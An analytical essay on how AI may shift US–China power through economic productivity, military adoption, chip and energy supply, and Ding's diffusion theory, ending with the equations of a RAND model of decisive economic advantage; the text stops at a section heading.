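# How AI affects great-power rivalry: economic growth, social cohesion, military uses and decision support

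## What national power is and the routes by which AI can change it

A great power is a state able to contest the leading states both economically and militarily. The United States and China are the clearest present cases, and most writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and great-power rivalry is about those two. AI can shift the balance between great powers by two routes. The first runs slowly through the whole society, as AI changes how much the economy produces and strengthens or strains the trust that lets a society act together. The second is direct, as armed forces build AI into weapons and operations, and commanders and heads of government take its advice. Each route contains several channels, which are causal paths from AI to a change in states' relative power or behavior.

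Relative power is a state's resources and capabilities compared with a rival's. A country can grow richer and still lose relative power. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Russia's output per person grew by 7 percent from 1830 to 1890, but the country fell far behind Britain and Germany, which industrialised early and more than doubled theirs. The same thing happened to China on a larger scale. Its share of world manufacturing fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

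### Resources, military capability and outcomes

Claims about AI and national power often shift between different meanings of "power". *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a report for US intelligence analysts by the American research organisation RAND, tried to define the term more precisely. Power can mean the resources a state has to draw on, such as people, money, technology and raw materials. It can also mean military capability, which is what the state's forces can do in combat, or outcomes, which are things the state gets, such as a won war or a concession in negotiations. The political scientist Robert Dahl had outcomes in mind when he defined power as A's ability to get B to do what B would otherwise not do.

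RAND places "national performance" between resources and military capability. The term refers to how well a government and its society turn their resources into something usable, given the outside pressures they face. RAND uses it to distinguish truly powerful countries from those that only appear powerful, which may have large forces and modern weapons but a weak foundation.

The link between capability and outcomes is weaker still. RAND cites a study by Frank Wayman, J. David Singer and Gary Goertz, who compared strength on the eve of war with the result. The militarily stronger opponents won less than half the time, and the weaker ones won almost two-thirds of their conflicts. The stronger side may have failed to mobilise its resources, or cared less about the dispute. Power may also not transfer between uses as money does, so a fleet that settles one dispute may be useless in the next.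 RAND's analysts therefore built a measure of what produces power, without claiming that power would get a country what it wants. Likewise, evidence that AI adds to a state's resources does not yet show who would win a war.

Even resources are easy to miscount. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley objects to ranking states by population and gross domestic product, because a large population consumes resources as well as producing them. He subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets, which makes China look weaker. In an overview for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), Ashley Tellis also warned against a narrow focus on military metrics, because scientific and technological advances can let a dynamic nation rapidly overtake its competitors in future capabilities.

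### From a model to the behaviour of states

Any account of AI and rivalry has to get through the same sequence:

AI capability → adoption → effect on output, or on fighting and deciding → relative power → behaviour of states

The chain can break anywhere, and history has many breaks at the second link. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collected several in CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). French inventors came up with exploding shells, and the British adopted them faster and used them better. The British in turn invented the aircraft carrier. Their navy already led the world in battleships, so it treated the carrier as a platform for spotter planes that would help the battleships aim. The United States and Japan saw a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship's dominance was over. CNAS concluded that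 AI's effect on national power would depend as much on how governments adopt and use it as on the technology itself. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of the rise of great powers on diffusion, the spread of a technology's use.)

One technology can change national power by both routes. Suppose a company sells a model that reads machines' sensor records and predicts which part will fail next, and manufacturers across a country install it. Their machines stand idle less often, so the same workers and equipment produce more goods, and annual growth rises from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. After ten years the economy is about 1 percent larger than it would have been. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $300 billion a year. The state can tax this extra output and spend the revenue on ships, research or pensions.

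The country's air force then applies the same model to its 200 fighters, raising the share fit to fly on a given day from 60 to 75 percent. Within months, it has 150 usable aircraft instead of 120, without adding any new ones. If the rival's factories and squadrons install an equally good model at the same pace, both countries are better off, but their relative power hardly changes.

The overlap is policy in the United States. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The same model may therefore be drafting sales forecasts for a retailer and options for a military staff within a month. Hegseth wants the models available to three million civilian and military personnel, at all levels of classification.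 One of his priority projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

### How the two routes differ

Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, as a critic of talk of an AI race points out in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. Users of a new technology need to make complementary investments and learn what it is good for. Hegseth's 30-day deadline is much shorter, but it applies to installing a model, and the carrier's history suggests that a service can take a long time to change how it fights after it gets a new technology. Hegseth evidently expects obstacles too, since he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive the department's rules.

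A rival can track the economic route fairly well from outside, because companies publish their revenues and governments publish national income. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, recommends these measures for judging technological strength. It is harder to work out how much of the total AI accounts for, and CEPA concedes that analysts can find statistics about the AI "race" to support whatever story they prefer. Military AI is hard to observe for a different reason. Scharre notes that AI systems cannot easily be counted, as ships and ballistic missiles can. An aircraft looks the same after a software update, and parts of Hegseth's strategy are in classified annexes. A rival may therefore know the budget but have little idea what the money bought, which makes it easier to assume the worst.

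Reversibility covers both whether an adopter can change its mind and whether a competitor can catch up. A military can change its mind quickly. According to *US AI arms race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that draws on New York Times reporting, the US Air Force told several of the largest defence contractors in mid-July 2026 to remove the AI company Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. The Pentagon changed course about a month later. No office could order a whole economy to drop a tool, or reverse that order, after thousands of firms had rebuilt their work around it.

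How quickly a rival can catch up depends more on the application of AI than on the route by which it changes national power. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe AI knowledge as leaky. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. CNAS expected military uses with commercial counterparts, such as image recognition, to spread fast for the same reason. Battle management has few civilian buyers, so a state can keep it from rivals for longer, as the United States did with stealth aircraft, where it held a lead for a generation.

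Firms and households decide for their own reasons whether to adopt AI in the economy. Governments can encourage them through measures such as public procurement, but cannot order productivity to rise. The state commands the armed forces, but its control over their use of AI is limited because private companies make the models. Hegseth told his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days and to avoid models whose makers' usage policies restrict lawful military applications. Such clauses would be largely unnecessary if vendors had no say in how their models are used. Firms and the state are less separate in China, which CNAS in 2018 credited with a significant edge in joining public and private effort, though even there private companies had led the way.

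### Arms race or general-purpose technology

The practice of separating these routes comes largely from a dispute over the phrase "AI arms race". AI and robotics researchers used it in a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons to describe something they wanted to prevent. In Washington it became an argument for moving faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the urgency to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder,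 2026) treats this episode as typical of arms-race rhetoric.

The opposing camp sees AI as what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and finds uses in most sectors. CNAS compared it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any particular weapon. It reasoned that AI could still affect the balance of power, because a state needs a strong economic base to sustain a military advantage over time, so a technology that remakes the base matters more than most weapons do. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) used this argument to criticize the United States for focusing too narrowly on defense. American public spending on AI research was concentrated in the Defense Department, while China's national plan covered areas ranging from industry and education to pensions and the courts.

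The Bennett School essay in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), argues that the leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese, are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that onlookers project that fight onto the two countries. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees. He sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

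The Bennett School is right that one country's growth need not come at the expense of another's living standards, but it can still reduce the other's relative power. If AI makes both countries richer but one gains much more, the other loses relative power even though its income has risen. On the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, states still compete for power, but the competition plays out more slowly.

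Advocates of the race view also have a good case, which rests mostly on time. A government that fears a war within five years cannot wait for productivity gains that may take twenty to appear in the statistics. It also cannot ignore what the other side automates. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what his country should do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad", while Americans kept people in charge. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and push them to respond. Scharre rejects the arms-race label but accepts that militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed" that leaves all of them worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and oppose treaty limits, arguing that AI can greatly amplify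 a state's power.

Military spending is a more measurable test of an arms race. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year in real terms, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. By Scharre's assessment, AI did not meet this test. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition". However, these figures are shares of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow very fast.

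In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That request exceeds Wallace's threshold. It would raise funding for the office for autonomous warfare from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, though part of that increase comes from a change in accounting. An official told Task & Purpose that the request puts all unmanned efforts under one office's oversight for the first time. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. Without that money, the overall increase is about 9 percent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. Wallace also requires a matching surge by the other side, so American figures alone cannot show whether there is a race. Still, the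 spending argument against the race view is much weaker than it was in 2021.

The hardest disagreement is over whether a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson concede that AI able to improve itself could give a durable advantage, but they doubt it would, because returns to research usually diminish and because limits on chips, industrial capacity and electricity would slow the leader while others caught up. The economist Jason Furman takes a middle position in Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, saying that being first will probably matter only in some areas. But a short lead could be enough for a state willing to use it. Arbel and Tokson make this point when they argue that the only lasting way to win a military race is to disable the competitor for good, by conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation.

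Military domination would take far more than a better AI model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. Most of these come from the economy.

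## How AI raises a country's output relative to its rivals

Economists attribute a country's output to labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a firm makes more goods with the same staff and equipment, its total factor productivity has risen. Rich countries already have plenty of capital, so most of their growth comes from productivity, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the president's 2026 economic report. Most of the growth people hope for from AI would also come from productivity.

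### From a task to an economy

AI changes an economy task by task. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on handling claims, and a model that reads the forms and photographs brings the cost down to $8 million. The saving is 20 percent, but it matters little to the country unless work of this kind makes up a large part of national output and many other firms do the same. For small changes, economists can put this in one line:

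productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

The share of output affected is the share of work that AI could help with, multiplied by the fraction of that work where firms actually use it. The cost saving has to be measured against total costs. A tool that saves a claims handler a quarter of her time cuts the cost of a claim by less than a quarter, because the insurer still pays for offices and computers, and now for the AI as well.

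Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a $20 trillion economy and access to the same models at the same price. In both, AI could help with tasks worth 30 percent of output and would save 20 percent on them. Firms in A use AI for half of those tasks, while firms in B use it for a tenth.

Country A: 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 3 percent, or $600 billion a year

Country B: 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.6 percent, or $120 billion a year

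Investment then enlarges both gains. Higher productivity makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them until the return falls back to normal. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of all income, output eventually rises by about one and a half times the productivity gain, or 4.5 percent in A and 0.9 percent in B. Adoption alone has therefore raised A's output by about 3.6 percent relative to B's. Spread over ten years, that adds about a third of a percentage point a year to A's growth relative to B's.

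A gap of one full point would do much more. If A grows by 2 percent a year for 20 years and B by 1 percent, A's economy becomes 49 percent larger and B's 22 percent larger. The two started level, and A is now about 22 percent bigger than B. AI could produce a gap that size by saving 30 percent on nearly half of everything A makes, while B got nothing at all. Few forecasters expect a rival to get nothing. The formula also treats AI as a one-off improvement, whereas better models keep raising both the share of work affected and the saving. (AI might speed up research as well, and whether a lead would then compound is a separate question.)

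### What economists have predicted

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who applied this kind of formula to the United States in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, a figure that the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* quotes. The formula gives that figure if, for example, AI saves about 14 percent on tasks worth just under 5 percent of output. Acemoglu started from the tasks that the models of the time could do, and most measurements of task savings then came from chatbots and code-completion tools, so his figure is now best read as an estimate of how much the AI of 2023 would have raised productivity.

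White House economists collected other estimates, ranging from about 1 percent of GDP to more than 45 percent. They list Acemoglu's estimate as a GDP gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent, which is larger than his productivity figure. Goldman Sachs put the gain at 7 percent of world output after ten years. In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated 20 to 45 percent for the United States by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat. For comparison, the White House cites an estimate that the whole information technology revolution accounts for about 14 percent of American GDP.

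Most of these figures concern absolute growth, and a global estimate like Goldman's doesn't show how relative power would change. Alonso and colleagues come closer to showing this. Their long-run estimate for the United States ranges from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, depending on whose work AI replaces. The high end applies if AI mostly replaces unskilled labour. In that case the gap between rich and poor countries widens, because poorer countries lose the advantage of having many low-wage workers.

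All of these estimates assume that people still do some of the work. If AI could do every task a person can, a country could add labour as fast as it could build machines. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth would then reach 45 percent a year. At that rate, a one-year head start would put a country further ahead of its rival than two decades of the one-point gap above. Economists disagree partly about arithmetic and partly about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the models he studied. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) contrasts him with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Anthropic, extrapolating from how people use its Claude models, estimated in late 2025 that models already on the market could raise annual American labour productivity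 growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade.

### What the economy shows so far

So far, building AI has affected the American economy more visibly than using it. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. When he entered this extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main macroeconomic model, GDP came out only about 0.3 percent higher than without it. Adding the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

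The gain is small because Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, national accountants add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, and the production counts in Taiwan's GDP. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back other investment. Construction spending on factories fell by 22 percent over the past year, though interest rates may not be the only reason. A government worried about its industrial base might care more about that decline than about the 0.3 percent gain.

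Estimates published a year earlier were much larger. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That was an accounting share, and Furman warned at the time that other sectors would probably have grown faster without the boom. White House economists calculated that AI investment had raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the same months, and suggested that this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's impact. It doesn't, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, while Acemoglu was estimating the gain from use. The figure from Furman's own simulations may be too low. He cautions in his notes on them in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and can understate real effects.

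Evidence that AI has raised productivity is weaker. American productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. In July 2026, Furman told the Chinese business reporter Feng (2026) that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD said he could find no contribution from total factor productivity in the 2024 and 2025 data, and that the change was negative for 2026.

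Furman attributes the weak numbers to differences in how firms use AI. Most have not used it on any scale. Some have hired people to work out what to do with it, so their hours have risen but their output has not. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a lot. He expects American labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year as the other firms catch up. This one-point increase matches the gap in the earlier example, but the United States would gain 22 percent on a rival over 20 years only if the rival's growth did not improve at all in that time.

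AI has gone furthest in software, but its gains there shrink between the task and the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

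People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release, and their speed has hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI output can replace this human work and find an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is very low, since a firm would need the two in fixed proportions at 0 and could trade one for the other smoothly at 1. If a product depended equally on code and human review, with that elasticity, tripling the code without adding review would raise output by about 24 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. More AI that writes code would then add almost nothing, but AI that can review it would add a great deal. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may have gained more.

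### Who uses AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of American firms using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to more than two-thirds, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. The US Census Bureau runs the broadest survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) recounts that 3.7 percent of businesses in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. That November the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, and the broader question alone raised the figure to between 17 and 18 percent. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

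Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) finds in the Census data that about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. The series may soon have another break in comparability, because since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the Bureau to ask businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence".

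Payment records give a higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the records come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be representative of American businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, with 69 percent of firms using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years, though they expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of American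 executives, describes adoption as widespread but shallow and reports that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive.

China's official figure for AI adoption is not comparable with the Census Bureau's 24.6 percent. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the country's planning agency puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 percent. That figure leaves out most small businesses, which pull the American average down, and "penetration" could mean anything from one camera on a production line to a redesigned factory.

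China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for full implementation of "AI Plus", a programme to put AI to work across the economy, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Officials have set up more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can test AI before paying to install it. Individual sectors have numerical targets. The industry ministry wants AI coding tools and platforms in use at more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, along with 100 model applications of AI agents in key industries, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). The government needs the growth to meet its goal of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that this requires growth of nearly 4.2 percent a year from 2026 on, while the workforce shrinks.

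### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding would expect a country's gains from AI to depend more on how widely it adopts the technology than on whether it builds the leading models. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past technological revolutions favoured the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whether or not it had invented it. He disputes the leading-sector theory, which most scholars of rising powers had relied on. It holds that a country takes the lead by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits. The theory implies that a country should spend on cutting-edge research, train an elite of scientists and keep its secrets from rivals.

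Ding tests the two accounts against three industrial revolutions. In the leading-sector account, Britain led the first because of its textiles and steam engines. Ding attributes its lead to the spread of machinery across many trades, which Britain managed because it had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Many had learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the second revolution, Germany had the top chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain, with machine tools and interchangeable parts that worked as well for sewing machines as for rifles.

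Japan is the most telling counterexample to the leading-sector theory. In the 1980s, Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to take over economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding locates the problem in the industries that used information technology intensively, where Japan's productivity fell far behind America's, even though it kept pace in the industries that produced the technology.

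He attributes such differences to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to businesses such as bakeries and banks. Education and training systems produce these engineers and also carry information between the people who develop the technology and those who apply it. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 companies in late 2025 seems to support this view. Companies named a lack of AI skills more often than any other barrier to wider use.

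On this basis, Ding rates the United States above China. In Ding (2023), *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told a Senate committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged on its capacity to spread innovations as well as make them. He thinks enthusiasm about Chinese electric cars mistakenly focuses on a leading sector, since AI is changing how companies make and run cars but cars do nothing for AI. He also thinks that Beijing's party-led methods suit high-speed rail better than AI, because small and medium-sized firms have to adopt AI for their own reasons. He criticizes Washington for concentrating on stopping inventions from leaking to China. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies, and says that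 national security circles are training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence.

Others see the roles reversed. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that America is chasing breakthroughs while China works on diffusion. Both Chan and Ding could be right, because Chan is describing what China is trying to do and Ding what its institutions can do. But Ding presented his evidence on China's capacity in 2023, before the current five-year plan, and the pilot bases target the very costs that keep smaller firms from adopting AI.

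In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful adoption, and by whose metrics. China's 80 percent figure shows why this matters, because diffusion theory is hard to test on a country whose government both sets the adoption target and reports the result.

David Kang doubts that the Japanese case supports the theory. Japan had far fewer people than the United States and would have needed several times America's output per person to match it, whereas China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter. Kang also blames Japan's stagnation on political complacency and a failure to reform. Ding replies that Japan came closer than Kang allows, since its GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65 percent. This answers Kang's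 point about size but does little to answer his point about politics, since a country that puts off reform for 30 years may fail to spread new technology for the same reasons it fails at other things.

Kang also raises an objection that deserved more attention: by Ding's own figures, productivity growth accounted for 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Much of that must have come from Chinese firms adopting methods invented abroad, which is diffusion. A country that did this for three decades seems unlikely to lack diffusion capacity, unless AI requires something that imported machinery did not.

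Daniel Drezner accepts the history but thinks it is of little use to governments. He argues that they cannot tell in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and that politicians have no reason to act if the effects take decades. Ding answers that researchers can already spot such technologies from patents, by counting how many different fields mention them. The objection is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because Carollo and colleagues find that AI already has the usual features of a general-purpose technology. The long delay is the more doubtful part of the objection, because firms can add AI to computers and networks they already own, while factories that switched to electric power had to install motors and wiring.

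Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion if it replaces workers quickly enough. That could undo Ding's skills argument, which depends on human engineers being scarce. They are scarce today, and the developers on GitHub who write three times as much code but release only a third more illustrate how human bottlenecks limit output. An AI agent that could install itself in a small firm, connect to its records and train the staff would make national differences in engineering education matter less and access to computing power matter more.

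Chip supply matters under both theories. Ding objects to American export controls on advanced chips as a leading-sector policy, designed to monopolise invention. But every use of a model takes computing time, so a country short of chips may also struggle to spread AI through its economy. The White House estimates that America had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the data behind its chart cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. It also notes that almost all Chinese models train on American hardware. Three historical cases favour Ding's theory over the leading-sector theory, but in none of them did one side control an input that the other needed for everyday use of the technology.

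### Who gains from supplying chips, energy and models

A country can also profit from AI by selling others what they need to run it. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that the American buildout alone will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. If Furman's import share is roughly right, a large part of that money will go abroad.

Taiwan is the clearest winner. TSMC, its largest chipmaker, produces the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan produces roughly 90 percent of two kinds of chemical essential to chipmaking. These positions bring income and leverage, because a buyer who loses access cannot go elsewhere. Some Taiwanese politicians speak of a "silicon shield"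 against a Chinese attack, since neither China nor the United States could easily bear the loss of the factories. That protection may weaken as production moves abroad. TSMC has committed $165 billion to plants in Arizona, although the United States will probably still make only about 28 percent of leading-edge chips in 2032. China has leverage of its own in rare earths, which makers of chips and data centre equipment need, and it has learned to use export controls as Washington does.

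China has the advantage in energy because it generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The International Energy Agency expects the two countries to account for 80 percent of the growth in data centres' electricity demand up to 2030. The Gulf states hoped that cheap land and power would win them a place in the industry, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates attracted large projects. But in early 2026 the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for oil, gas and the Qatari helium that chipmakers use for cooling.

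American companies dominate the market for models. In August 2025, American services drew 93 percent of visits to the major American and Chinese chatbot sites, according to RAND research cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. This lead is not secure, because customers can easily switch. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, China's share rose ten points to 13 percent within two months, then fell to around 6 percent. Chinese developers also give many of their models away. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, treat this as a bid for influence and want Washington to support open American models in response.

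Selling models may bring a country less than its market share suggests, because prices are falling fast. The White House reports that the cost of a given amount of AI output falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the model. At that rate, much of the benefit goes to buyers, wherever they are. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore rank near the top in Microsoft's estimates of how many people use generative AI, and the United States ranks 24th. A French insurer that handles claims with a free Chinese model adds to France's output, while the Chinese developer may earn nothing.

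## When an economic lead fades and when it grows

A French insurer's use of a free Chinese model is a small example of how a technological lead fades. Rivals copy, buy, steal and invest until they catch up, as they did with Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. A first-mover advantage in AI is a temporary lead of this kind in capability, use or hardware. Some people expect AI leads to last longer. The White House asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", like the one when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the belief that a lead would last, would endanger national security.

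Whether an economic lead lasts depends on whether being ahead helps a country get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models this mathematically. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback widens the leader's economic lead until the follower cannot restore the balance in the time that matters. The direction of the gap matters more than its size. A country three times as rich as its rival has no decisive advantage if the rival is steadily catching up, while a country only 20 percent richer may have one if feedback is widening its lead. Sytsma adapted the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination. Sytsma's term covers only resources, and he leaves open whether a leader could or would use them to coerce anyone.

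### The RAND model

Sytsma compares two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each produces a single good from capital, human labour and AI labour. He assumes AI can do everything a human worker can. He tracks three gaps between the blocs: how productive their AI and methods are (technology, x), how much work they give to AI (deployment, z), and the chips, data centres and power they have to run it (hardware, h).

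All the gaps are in natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so with repeated doubling a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. This is why the model can produce enormous differences within 20 years.

Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

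change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The table explains the other symbols and gives the range of values that Sytsma tried.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | What a technology gap does by itself. It shrinks if λx is negative, because the follower copies, and grows if λx is positive, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
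| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much AI improves through wider use, which brings data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How strongly an income lead feeds investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
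| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| η | How much work a unit of AI does compared with a person | 1 to 16 |

A λx of −0.14 would halve a technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. A head start of 0.5 in technology would put the leader about 65 percent ahead after one year. In the model, head starts last between 3 and 24 months and then fade.

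The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. Sytsma based λz on the spread of smartphones, and λh on how long it takes to build data centres and chip plants (2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant). He set the upper limit for η by assuming a machine that works 168 hours a week instead of 40 and is up to four times as efficient as a person. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ, so he let them range from no effect to a dominant one.

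The last ingredient is ordinary capital. It earns 30 percent of income in the model, so when hardware is plentiful the income gap is

y = 0.3 × (capital gap) + 0.7 × (x + z)

With fast capital, investors immediately build up machinery to match the leader's higher productivity. The capital and income gaps then both equal x + z. With slow capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at 7 to 12 percent a year. A leader 2.7 times as productive would be 2.7 times as rich with fast capital, but only twice as rich at first with slow capital.

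### When the gap grows

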